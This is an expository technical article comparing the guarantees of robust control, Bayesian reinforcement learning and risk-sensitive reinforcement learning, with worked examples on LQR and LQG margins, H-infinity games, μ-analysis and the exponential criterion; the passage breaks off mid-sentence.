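# Robust control, Bayesian reinforcement learning and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning: what they guarantee, and what survives in deep continuous control

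## What a robustness guarantee says

Robust control, Bayesian reinforcement learning and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning are three families of methods for choosing actions over time when their results are uncertain. Robust control comes from engineering, where a designer has an approximate model of a machine and wants a control rule that still works on the real one. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Bayesian reinforcement learning keeps a probability distribution over the ways the world might work. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does. All three can come with mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees cover different kinds of uncertainty and bound different quantities.

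### Decisions over time

The usual framework is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. An agent picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines the process by a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the past affects the next state only through the current state and action.

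A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. The return of one trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of an immediate one, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10. The value of a state is the expected return from there onwards. For a given policy, the expected return after taking action a in state s satisfies

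Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the policy picks there. The step that takes any guess for Q, puts it into the right-hand side and reads off a new guess is the Bellman operator. The true Q is its fixed point, the one guess that the step leaves unchanged. A critic is a learned estimate of Q.

Control theory calls the policy a controller and the system it controls the plant, and it minimises a cost where reinforcement learning maximises a reward. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) proves that this change of sign leaves the optimal policies unchanged whenever the objective is linear in the step-by-step costs, which covers total, discounted and average cost. Objectives that give bad outcomes more weight are not linear in this way, and with them one must also remember that bad outcomes are low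 returns in reinforcement learning but high costs in control.

The two fields also write down the dynamics differently. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning treats the next state as a draw from a probability distribution, while control theory usually writes it as f(s, a) + η, where f is a physical law and η is a disturbance. The difference matters because a distribution lends itself to averaging, while a disturbance with no distribution attached lends itself to a bound on its size. In control, f is typically a nominal model, meaning one that the designer starts from and expects to be somewhat wrong.

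### Actor-critic learning and continuous control

When a problem has few states and actions, a computer can store Q in a table and alternate between evaluating the current policy and switching, in every state, to the action with the highest Q. In continuous control, states and actions are real numbers, so a table can't list them all. The standard test problems are simulated robots, such as the Half-Cheetah that Vernade and colleagues use. It has six joints and should run as far as it can within a time limit. Each action consists of six torques between −1 and 1, so even a crude grid of ten levels per joint would leave a million actions to compare in every state.

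Actor-critic methods replace both steps with neural networks that learn from samples. The actor is the policy network, which maps the state to the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each joint. The agent samples its torques from these distributions and stores every transition in a buffer. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch from the buffer (typically 256 transitions for the Half-Cheetah), moves the critic's estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), and shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimated Q-values. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular version, trains two critics to reduce overestimation and adds a bonus to the objective for keeping the policy random. In the experiment by Vernade and colleagues, the Half-Cheetah learned to run with SAC after about 200,000 samples.

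### Bad luck, ignorance and the wrong kind of model

A policy can perform worse than expected for several reasons, which a coin bet can illustrate. Suppose a gambler wins 1 for each head and loses 1 for each tail over ten flips. If the coin is fair and the gambler knows it, the expected total is zero and the standard deviation is about 3.2. Because the gambler's model is correct, any loss is due to chance. Randomness of this kind, which remains however much data one collects, is called aleatoric uncertainty.

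Now suppose the coin's probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. The first flip is still fifty-fifty and the expected total is still zero, but the standard deviation rises to about 4.9 because all ten flips share the same unknown bias. Of the variance of 24.4, the flips contribute 8.4 and the bias contributes 16. The uncertainty about the bias is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge and data reduces it. Seven heads in ten flips would raise the probability of the 0.7 coin from 50 to about 97 percent, though the outcome of the eleventh flip would still be uncertain.

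The remaining case is worse because the truth lies outside the class of models under consideration, so more data can make an observer more confident without correcting the error. Suppose a machine strictly alternates heads and tails, but the observer considers only coins with a fixed bias and independent flips. As data comes in, the observer becomes ever more certain that the bias is one half and that no flip is predictable, even though every flip after the first can be predicted from the one before it.

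Economists have separate names for these situations. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses "risk" for uncertainty under one fully specified probability model, "ambiguity" for uncertainty about which model in a set is correct when the truth is assumed to lie in the set, and "misspecification" for the possibility that the truth lies outside it. Machine learning terminology is less consistent. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), for example, counts everything that is not aleatoric as epistemic, which includes both a wrong parameter and a wrong model class. Robustness requires separating these two errors, because more data can correct a wrong parameter but not a wrong model class.

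Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how misspecification can harm a reinforcement learner. Their agent must walk ten steps along a corridor, with a reward of −1 per step, and wins a prize if it arrives when an indicator light is at full strength. The light follows a fixed pattern, but predicting it requires remembering the previous observation, and the agent's model uses only the current one. At best, such a model gives each of two prize lights a one-in-three chance of coming on, and therefore gives the prize a one-in-nine chance, although nothing in the corridor is random. Agents that planned with this model never learned a good policy, while an agent that used no model did. When Talvitie and colleagues raised the number of prize lights from two to ten, which doesn't change the task, the model's probability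 of a prize fell to 1 in 59,049.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric (due to chance) or epistemic (due to lack of knowledge) also depends on the chosen model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss stops looking random to someone who knows the full physical state of the coin. So when a method is said to handle aleatoric uncertainty, one should ask what its model leaves out and treats as chance.

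### What each tradition was built for

Risk-sensitive methods mainly address bad outcomes that occur by chance. They reduce the distribution of returns to one number that penalises low returns, which requires probabilities for the outcomes. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that such methods had typically dealt with the environment's inherent randomness and not with uncertainty about the model. Bayesian reinforcement learning addresses that uncertainty. It starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over models, and updates it after every observed transition. Its standard form maximises the expected return under that belief, so it makes good use of information but does not account for how widely returns vary.

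Robust methods also address ignorance about the true model, but without assigning probabilities to the possible models. The designer specifies a set of models and looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across the set. Rigter (2022) observes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that the usual version for Markov decision processes, where the set contains possible transition probabilities, still evaluates a policy in each model by its expected return. This guards against a wrong model but ignores chance variation in returns within each model. That is reasonable when a policy runs many times and the variation averages out, but less so for a patient who will undergo a treatment once.

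*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) uses the example of a taxi navigation system that must choose a route when the day's traffic conditions are unknown (epistemic uncertainty) and the traffic lights are unpredictable (aleatoric uncertainty). The direct route through the centre is fastest on average but occasionally very slow. Even given the traffic conditions, a risk-sensitive planner might avoid the centre because of the lights. A Bayesian planner would learn during the day which roads are busy. A robust planner would pick the route with the shortest expected time under the worst traffic pattern in its set, which might almost never occur.

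None of the three approaches fully solves misspecification, though robust control addresses it most directly. Its designers surround the nominal model with perturbations that represent the dynamics they left out. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, notes that the resulting set includes models of arbitrarily large order, which can be far more complicated than the nominal one. The guarantee can therefore hold even if the nominal model is the wrong kind of model, as long as the real system lies in the set. Bayesian reinforcement learning tolerates less misspecification, because no amount of data can correct a prior that assigns zero probability to the true model and everything close to it.

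Decision theorists have tried to write the concern down directly. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, score a decision f by

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) }.

Here u is utility, Q is the set of models q the decision maker takes seriously, p is any probability model, and c(p, q) is a penalty that is zero only when p and q are equal. If the penalty is infinite for every p outside Q, the formula reduces to the ordinary worst case over Q. If it is finite, the decision maker also hedges against models outside Q, but gives them less weight the further they lie from Q.

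### The four parts of a guarantee

In *Feedback Control Theory*, Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990) say that robustness is meaningful only with respect to a controller, a set of plants, and some characteristic that holds for every plant in the set. Four parts are more useful for comparing guarantees across the three traditions: the uncertainty set, the quantity that the guarantee bounds, the premises, and the computation that certifies the bound.

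One of their example plants is simple enough to analyze by hand. Its state x is the deviation from a target, which changes at the rate 2x + ku, where u is the control input. Without control, the deviation grows. The strength k of the input is constant, but the designer knows only that it lies between 0.1 and 10. With the simplest controller, u = −cx, the rate of change becomes (2 − kc)x, and the deviation decays to zero if kc is greater than 2.

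The uncertainty set here is the interval from 0.1 to 10. In a robust Markov decision process, it would be a set of transition probabilities. Bayesian methods replace the set with a belief over models. A risk-sensitive method may assume a single model and consider only the randomness within it.

This guarantee covers only whether x returns to zero. A more demanding guarantee could cover the worst-case gain (the largest ratio of output energy to disturbance energy), the expected return in the worst model, or the average return over the worst 5 percent of runs. Two guarantees over the same set can differ a lot in strength, because a system may be stable for every k and still respond badly for most of them.

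The hardest case is the weakest input, k = 0.1, so checking that one case shows that any c above 20 works for every plant in the interval. For larger problems, computing the worst case is often the bottleneck, because a guarantee requires its value or at least a bound on it.

The argument assumed that the law is linear, that k does not change over time, that the sensor reads x exactly, and that u acts at once and can be as large as the controller demands. The guarantee can fail when one of these assumptions is false. For example, c = 25 satisfies the guarantee, but if the input arrives a hundredth of a second late, the deviation at k = 10 oscillates with growing amplitude. The arithmetic is still correct, but it applies only to a set of systems that have no delay.

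A larger set can also make a design less safe. If the designer had known that k lies between 4 and 6, any c above 0.5 would have been enough, and a controller with c = 1 would have tolerated a delay of about a fifth of a second. The wide interval required a high gain, which made the loop sensitive to delay. Control engineers call a design conservative when it gives up performance to protect against plants that cannot occur. Doyle and colleagues deliberately accept some conservatism because a larger set is often easier to handle mathematically than the exact one. They also concede that moving from the model to the real system will always require a "leap of faith".

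### Guarantees and tests

A good test result is a different kind of evidence from a guarantee. Vernade and colleagues describe a cultural split in which control researchers expect a formal certificate, while reinforcement learning researchers mostly judge a method by its scores on standard benchmarks. A score measures how a policy performed under the conditions tested. It may be very informative about those conditions and similar ones, but it does not define a set of conditions over which that performance is guaranteed.

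Their Half-Cheetah experiment shows that a policy can score well and still be fragile. They trained a SAC policy for a million steps, froze it and deployed it. It ran well for 200,000 steps, but performance dropped sharply when they halved the damping in all six joints, as lubrication might. They also tested a hybrid in which SAC chooses target angles for the joints and an adaptive controller retunes itself to follow them. The hybrid recovered. To make it work with the robot's nonlinear contact dynamics, however, they had to alter the adaptive rule in a way that, by their own account, does not preserve the theoretical guarantees of the linear case. The hybrid therefore succeeded at one changed damping value but has no certificate for any other. The controller with c = 25 has a certificate for every k in the interval, including untested values, yet it would fail on hardware with a delay of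 a hundredth of a second if k were 10.

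## Robust control of linear systems

By 1975, control engineers could compute the optimal controller for any linear model with a quadratic cost, but their first attempts to use the method on realistic problems were disappointing. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, the introduction to a journal issue on stability margins, recall a classified study in which such a controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended with a call for "common sense" changes to the theoretical design. These controllers were optimal for their models, but the theory gave no measure of how much model error they could tolerate, and robust control began as an attempt to provide one.

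### Gain and phase margins

The simplest of these optimal controllers is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). In continuous time, its model is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where A and B are known matrices. LQR minimises the integral over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, which penalises deviations and control effort with weights Q and R that the designer picks. The best controller is linear, u = −Kx with K = R⁻¹BᵀP, and the cost still to come from state x is xᵀPx. The matrix P solves the Riccati equation

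AᵀP + PA + Q − PBR⁻¹BᵀP = 0.

Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum's textbook includes a one-dimensional plant whose deviation x changes at the rate 2x + ku. If the designer assumes k = 1 and uses scalar weights q and r, the equation gives u = −cx with c = 2 + √(4 + q/r), which is never below 4. The loop is stable whenever kc is greater than 2, so for any choice of weights, the true k can drop to half its assumed value or rise without limit and the deviation still decays.

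The gain margin is the range of factors by which a loop's gain can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. The phase margin is the extra phase lag, in degrees, that the loop can have before it becomes unstable. In continuous time, LQR guarantees a gain margin from ½ to infinity and a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, for any number of states.

Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws with a Specified Gain and Phase*, trace both margins to an inequality that Rudolf Kalman proved. Cut the loop at the actuator and inject a sine wave of frequency ω. It comes back multiplied by a complex number, −L(jω). If L equals −1, the wave sustains itself and the loop is on the edge of instability. For an LQR with one input, Kalman's inequality is

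|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency,

so L never enters the disc of radius 1 around −1. Multiplying the gain by k moves the critical point from −1 to −1/k, which stays inside this disc for every k above ½. At a frequency where L has size 1, it must also be at least 60 degrees away from −1, because any closer point on the unit circle lies inside the disc.

The proof in *gain margins lqr* (2017) shows that xᵀPx keeps falling when the actuator gain is n times its assumed value, without using frequency-domain analysis. In the one-dimensional plant, the rate of change is −(q + (2n − 1)rc²)x², which is negative for every n ≥ ½. Since this holds at each instant, n can vary over time.

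For plants with several inputs, Safonov and Fan credit the gain margins to a 1975 master's thesis by P. K. Wong. In 1976, Safonov and Michael Athans extended the result to phase shifts of up to 60 degrees in all input channels at once. Kashyap and Lessard point out in *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) that the multi-input guarantee also requires a weight matrix R that does not couple the channels that vary independently. If R couples them, an arbitrarily small perturbation in a single channel can destabilise the loop in some plants.

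Engineers still rely on the theorem. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR-based flight controller with a rival nonlinear design. The rival's margins were just as large on the plant tested, but the theorem guarantees the LQR margins at every flight condition a production design would cover. The guarantee applies only at the actuators. On the yaw-rate sensor, the LQR-based design tolerated a gain increase of at most 32 decibels, a factor of about 40. Zhang and Fu (1996), in *A revisit to the gain and phase margins of linear quadratic regulators*, likewise caution that an LQR can have a very small margin to variations in the gain or phase of the plant itself.

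The delay a loop can tolerate depends on how fast the loop reacts as well as on its phase margin. With c = 4, the one-dimensional loop has a phase margin of exactly 60 degrees and tolerates a delay of 0.30 seconds. With c = 40, the phase margin rises to 87 degrees, but a delay of only 0.04 seconds destabilises the loop because it reacts much faster.

### LQG has no guaranteed margins

LQR requires the full state, but sensors often measure only part of it, with noise. Linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control therefore adds a Kalman filter, which predicts the state from the model, corrects the prediction with each measurement, and passes the estimate to the LQR. The combination is optimal if the model is right and the noise is Gaussian. However, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows with a two-state counterexample that LQG, unlike LQR, has no guaranteed margins.

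Two numbers describe the design in his example: q, the weight on the state, and σ, the assumed intensity of the random disturbance. Let f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the true actuator gain is m times the assumed one, the loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 1, an actuator that is 6 percent too strong is enough to destabilise the loop, and the margin shrinks towards zero as q or σ grows. The weakness is in the filter, which uses the assumed gain to predict the effect of every control input, so an error in that gain corrupts the estimate the controller acts on. At the time, engineers often raised the assumed noise or lowered the penalty on control effort to try to make a design less sensitive, but in this example both changes shrink the margin.

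Doyle's result rules out a margin guarantee that holds for every plant, so designers have to check the margins case by case. An LQG design can still have good margins. An informal note, *doyle counterexample*, recomputes the margins with a different noise model. At a very high assumed noise level, the gain margin recovers to between 0.47 and 167 and the phase margin to 61 degrees, close to the LQR values.

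Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, converted an instance of Doyle's example to discrete time, sampled every 0.1 seconds. The optimal controller has a gain margin from 0.9802 to 1.0007 and a phase margin of 0.07 degrees, so an actuator that is 0.1 percent too strong makes the loop unstable. They then searched for a controller by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points, without using the structure of the LQG solution. The best controller they found had an LQG cost 8.3 percent above the optimum and was almost as fragile, with a gain margin from 0.963 to 1.011. The fragility therefore comes from the objective and the missing measurements, and changing the optimiser doesn't remove it. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, prove that a similar example is also hard to learn from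 data.

The problem still turns up in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) designs controllers for LIGO, the US gravitational-wave observatory. Every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin, so the paper adds an explicit robustness constraint to the design.

Discrete time weakens the guarantees for LQR too, even when the controller sees the whole state. If the system is x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t), with a greater than 1 and u = −Kx, and the actuator gain is off by a factor k, the loop is stable only when k lies between (a − 1)/K and (a + 1)/K. The largest tolerable factor is (a + 1)/(a − 1) times the smallest, whatever K the designer picks. Sampling the one-dimensional plant every 0.1 seconds gives a = 1.22 and a ratio of 10. Sampling it every 1.15 seconds gives a = 10, so an uncorrected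 deviation grows tenfold between samples, and the ratio drops to 1.22. The ratio approaches 1 as a grows, so no fixed margin holds for all such plants. Shaked (1986), in *Guaranteed stability margins for the discrete-time linear quadratic optimal regulator*, derives margins for discrete time, but they depend on the matrices of the particular system.

### Worst-case gain and the small-gain theorem

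Gain and phase margins describe simple errors at one point in the loop. A model can be wrong in several ways at once, and it can leave out dynamics, such as the bending of a robot arm the designer assumed was rigid. Robust control treats such errors as a disturbance w that enters the nominal model, and measures how strongly the loop amplifies w.

The energy of a signal is the sum of its squares over time. The worst-case gain of a stable loop, also called the H-infinity norm, is the square root of the largest possible ratio of output energy to disturbance energy when the loop starts from rest. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies*, define it through the worst disturbance with energy of at most 1. This is enough for a linear system because doubling the disturbance doubles every signal in the loop, which multiplies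 both energies by four and leaves their ratio unchanged. A bound for small disturbances therefore holds for disturbances of every size. Linearity also lets engineers split a disturbance into sine waves and find the worst case by scanning over frequencies. An actuator with a maximum force breaks the scaling, because a large enough disturbance exceeds what it can counteract.

The small-gain theorem turns this number into a statement about model error. Suppose the nominal loop turns w into an output z with worst-case gain g, and the neglected dynamics, usually written Δ, feed z back into w with gain at most δ. If an outside disturbance v also enters, then, writing ‖·‖ for the square root of a signal's energy,

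‖z‖ ≤ g‖w‖ and ‖w‖ ≤ δ‖z‖ + ‖v‖, so ‖z‖ ≤ g‖v‖/(1 − gδ).

The last step requires gδ < 1, which makes signals shrink on each trip around the loop and keeps the output energy finite. A loop with a worst-case gain of 2 can therefore tolerate any Δ with a gain below ½. The argument also holds for nonlinear Δ, and Hu and colleagues note that Δ may vary over time or have its own dynamics.

H-infinity control seeks a controller that minimises the worst-case gain, or at least keeps it below a chosen level γ. This requirement is stricter than stability. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2019) explain in *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* that the LQR cost grows to infinity as a controller approaches instability, so minimising it keeps the loop stable. The cost they minimise under an H-infinity constraint stays finite at the edge of the constraint, so a low cost does not show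 that the controller meets the robustness requirement.

### The game between controller and disturbance

One way to find such a controller is to imagine an opponent who picks the disturbance. Safonov and Fan trace the idea to a 1967 paper by J. Medanic and a 1977 theory by E. F. Mageirou and Y. C. Ho, which others rediscovered ten years later. At each step of the game, the controller pays

x² + u² − γ²w²

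and tries to keep the total low, while the opponent tries to make it high. The last term charges the opponent γ² per unit of disturbance energy. If the controller, starting from x = 0, can hold the total at or below zero against every disturbance, then the energy of x and u together is at most γ² times the energy of w. That is precisely a worst-case gain of at most γ.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, solve the game by working backwards in time. For the scalar system

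x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

suppose that the cost from the next step onwards is P times the square of the next state. The opponent, who sees u before moving, maximises P(x + u + w)² − γ²w². The coefficient of w² is P − γ². If P is greater than γ², a larger disturbance always does more damage than it costs, and the total has no upper limit. If P is below γ², the opponent's best move is w = P(x + u)/(γ² − P), and the result is M(x + u)² with

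M = γ²P/(γ² − P).

The controller now minimises u² + M(x + u)². Its best move is u = −Kx with K = M/(1 + M), and the cost from the current step onwards is (1 + K)x². In the long run this must equal Px², so P = 1 + K. Substituting for M gives the Riccati equation of the game,

P² − P = γ²/(γ² − 1), with P < γ².

The steps are the same with matrices. M becomes P + P(γ²I − P)⁻¹P, the Riccati equation becomes P = Q + AᵀMA − AᵀMB(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA, and the condition is that γ²I − P is positive definite. Lee and colleagues show that the total stays finite only if such a P exists, so a simple way to find the smallest attainable gain is to lower γ until the equation has no valid solution. Hu and colleagues note that the same kind of Riccati equation arises for Gaussian noise with an exponential cost.

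### A worked example

When γ is very large, the penalty on disturbances is so high that the opponent barely uses them, and the scalar equation reduces to P² − P = 1. This is the LQR case, with P = 1.618 and K = 0.618. If w is random noise with variance 1, the average cost per step of any controller with K between 0 and 2 is (1 + K²)/(1 − (1 − K)²), which is also 1.618 for the LQR. Lowering γ raises K. At γ = √2, P = 2 and K = 1. P then equals γ², its upper limit in the game, and no controller achieves a worst-case gain below √2.

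| Controller | K | Average cost | Worst-case gain | Largest tolerable actuator gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.90 | 3.24 × nominal |
| Game with γ = 2 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 1.66 | 2.64 × nominal |
| Smallest worst-case gain | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 × nominal |

The worst disturbance for the LQR is a long, steady push. If w stays at 1, the state settles at 1.618 and the input at −1, so the cost per step is 3.618, the square of 1.90. If w alternates between 1 and −1, the cost per step is only 0.72. Random noise contains all frequencies equally, so the LQR's low cost at high frequencies makes up for its high cost at low frequencies. With K = 1, the controller cancels the entire deviation at every step, and its cost per step is 2 at every frequency, which gives it a lower peak than the LQR but a higher average.

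The last column of the table ranks the controllers in the opposite order. If the actuator is k times as strong as the model assumes, the closed loop is x(t+1) = (1 − kK)x(t), which is stable for k between 0 and 2/K. The LQR tolerates an actuator up to 3.24 times as strong as assumed, while the controller with the smallest worst-case gain tolerates only a factor of 2. The LQR loop also remains stable with an extra delay of one step, whereas with K = 1 the same delay makes the deviation oscillate forever.

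This doesn't contradict the small-gain theorem, because the two measures concern different errors. The worst-case gain here covers any error that depends on x and u together. For an error of the form w = αx + βu, the theorem guarantees stability with K = 1 whenever √(α² + β²) is below 0.71, but under the LQR only when it is below 0.53. If the true plant is x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + 0.7u(t), which has a less stable state and a weaker actuator than the model, the deviation shrinks by 20 percent per step with K = 1 and grows by 7 percent per step under the LQR. If the true plant is x(t+1) = x(t) + 2.5u(t), the LQR is stable and K = 1 is not, so which controller is more robust depends on the uncertainty set.

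Doyle's example has the same feature. According to *doyle counterexample*, a tuned textbook PID controller, which reacts to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, tolerates any gain from a third of its nominal value upwards. The LQG controller with q = σ = 1 tolerates only 0.92 to 1.06 times its nominal gain. But the PID loop becomes unstable with a delay of 0.08 time units, while the LQG loop can handle 0.13.

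### The cost of robustness

In the worked example, moving from the LQR to the game with γ = 2 removes about half of the avoidable worst-case gain and raises the average cost by 3.4 percent. Removing all of the avoidable gain raises the average cost by 24 percent relative to the LQR.

Lee and colleagues study how this trade-off depends on the system. Their disturbance combines random noise with an adversarial component whose average power is limited. The optimal controller is again the one from the game, with a value of γ that depends on the noise level and the adversary's power limit. They bound how much more this controller costs on average than the LQR when the adversarial component is absent. For a given system, both the upper and lower bounds shrink in proportion to 1/γ⁴ as γ grows. In the scalar example, the extra cost is 0.055 at γ = 2, 0.0026 at γ = 4 and 0.00015 at γ = 8. Each doubling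 of γ therefore divides it by roughly 16 to 21, close to the factor of 16 implied by 1/γ⁴.

The upper bound also grows when the system is poorly controllable, meaning that the input has difficulty moving the state in some direction. The lower bound grows when disturbances can easily move the state under LQR control. Lee and colleagues illustrate the first effect with a two-state system in which the input moves one state directly and the other only through a coupling. As they weakened the coupling, the gap between the LQR and the robust controller widened. This is a problem for designers because hard-to-control systems are often the ones that most need protection.

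They also simulated a linearised Boeing 747 with four controllers. Under purely random noise, the LQR had the lowest cost and their controller came close. When the mean of the noise drifted slowly, their controller had the lowest cost. It also did best against the worst-case disturbance, but they had designed it for that disturbance. The drifting-mean test is more informative, though it's a single simulation of a linear model.

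### Structured uncertainty and μ-analysis

The small-gain theorem can be very conservative. For the LQR in the scalar example, it certifies actuator factors between 0.47 and 1.53, because it guards against a wider set of errors that could involve x and u together. If only the actuator is uncertain, the relevant gain is from w to u, which is 1. The certified range then widens to between 0 and 2 and includes actuators with unmodelled dynamics. If the factor is also known to be constant, the exact limit of 3.24 applies.

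With several uncertain components, the designer can put each one in its own block, so that Δ becomes a block-diagonal matrix. Let the matrix M describe how the nominal loop connects the blocks at a given frequency. A signal can sustain itself in the loop if det(I − MΔ) = 0. The structured singular value, which Doyle introduced in 1982 and named μ, is

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the given structure for which det(I − MΔ) = 0),

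or zero if no such Δ exists. If the peak of μ over all frequencies is 2, the loop tolerates every combination of stable block errors with gains below ½.

A two-by-two example shows why the structure of the error matters. Suppose M has 0.5 in both diagonal entries, 10 in the upper right and 0 in the lower left. Its gain is about 10, so the small-gain theorem allows errors up to about 0.1. But if the error matrix Δ is diagonal, with entries δ₁ and δ₂, then det(I − MΔ) = (1 − 0.5δ₁)(1 − 0.5δ₂), which is zero only when δ₁ or δ₂ equals 2. The small-gain test ignores this diagonal structure and so understates the tolerance by a factor of about 20.

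Now suppose M has zeros on the diagonal and 10 in the other two entries. The determinant is 1 − 100δ₁δ₂. Either error alone is harmless at any size, but two simultaneous errors of 0.1 destabilise the loop. Testing one loop at a time would miss this. Safonov and Fan report that such testing was common practice until the late 1970s, despite earlier warnings, and that Doyle published a counterexample to it in 1979.

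Kashyap and Lessard use μ to extend the LQR margins to teams of controllers, such as drones in formation, where each controller sees only part of the state. They prove that each input keeps its gain margin from ½ to infinity and its phase margin of 60 degrees, provided that each input acts directly only on its own subsystem and the cost doesn't couple the inputs. These margins hold even though the optimal controllers must estimate what they can't see, much as in LQG. In a two-controller example, the gain margin deteriorated severely when one input also acted directly on the other subsystem.

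The main difficulty with μ is computing it. The standard method rescales the signals between the blocks to make the ordinary gain of M as small as possible. In the first matrix above, rescaling can shrink the entry of 10 towards zero and bring the gain down to the true value of 0.5. Safonov and Fan report that finding the best rescaling is a convex problem, which computers can solve reliably, and that the result equals μ for up to three blocks if the errors are complex-valued. With more blocks, the method gives an upper bound on μ. A certificate based on this bound is still valid, but the test may reject a safe controller.

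## Exponential utility and its link to the worst case

The H-infinity game protects a controller against an opponent and uses no probabilities. Risk-sensitive control uses a single probability model and changes how it averages outcomes. With an exponential average, the two approaches lead to the same equations. Ronald Howard and James Matheson studied the exponential criterion for Markov decision processes in 1972. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jacobson proposed it for linear systems with quadratic cost in 1973, and Whittle generalised it in 1981.

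### The exponential criterion

Let R be the return and β a positive number. The exponential criterion is

J(β) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)],

where log is the natural logarithm. The exponential gives low returns more weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. J(β) is the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed return that the agent would value as highly as the gamble. For small β,

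J(β) = E[R] − (β/2) Var(R) + (β²/6) E[(R − E[R])³] − …

The second term subtracts variance, and the third lowers the score of gambles with a long tail of bad outcomes. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) notes that the exponential takes all moments of the payoff into account. If R has a normal distribution, the series stops after the variance term. Some papers drop the minus signs, so a negative β means risk aversion.

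Suppose R is 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. Its mean and variance are both 9. At β = 0.05, the criterion is 8.74 and the mean-variance approximation gives 8.78. At β = 0.5, E[exp(−βR)] is 0.9e⁻⁵ + 0.1 = 0.106, so the criterion is 4.49, while the approximation gives 6.75. Raising the larger return from 10 to 100 would increase the criterion only to 4.61, because the zero return alone contributes 0.1 to the expectation. The same β can therefore be mildly risk-averse when returns are around 1 and close to a pure worst-case criterion when they are in the tens.

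### Risk aversion as a worst case

The link to robustness uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q departs from a distribution P:

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log(Q/P)].

In words, it is the average strength of the evidence for Q over P that one observation provides when Q is true. It is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and infinite if Q allows an outcome that P rules out. The link is the identity

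−(1/β) log E_P[exp(−βR)] = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P) }.

The right-hand side describes an opponent who may replace the nominal distribution P with any Q but incurs a penalty for the change. It is Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues' misspecification formula with a single model in the set and KL/β as the penalty. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses the identity to connect robust control with risk-sensitive preferences.

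The proof takes a few lines. Let Z = E_P[exp(−βR)], and define Q* by multiplying each outcome's probability under P by exp(−βR)/Z. Substituting Q* into the definition of the divergence gives, for any Q,

KL(Q‖Q*) = KL(Q‖P) + β E_Q[R] + log Z.

Dividing by β and rearranging,

E_Q[R] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P) = −(1/β) log Z + (1/β) KL(Q‖Q*).

The last term is never negative and vanishes at Q = Q*, so the minimum is −(1/β) log Z.

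For the bet at β = 0.5, Q* raises the probability of the bad outcome from 0.1 to 0.94, which gives an expected return of 0.57. The divergence is 1.96, and dividing it by β gives the opponent's penalty of 3.92. The expected return and the penalty add up to 4.49, as before.

The identity also gives a guarantee. Since no Q can do better for the opponent than Q*,

E_Q[R] ≥ J(β) − KL(Q‖P)/β for every Q.

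If the true probability of the bad outcome is 0.2, the divergence from the nominal model is 0.044 and the true expected return is 8. The guaranteed expected return is only 4.40 with β = 0.5, but exactly 8 with β = 0.081. A designer who wants a tight guarantee therefore has to match β to the size of the likely model error.

Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, turn this into a bound on the probability of a low return. If returns never exceed R_max and the true distribution is within a divergence ε of the nominal one, then in the notation used here

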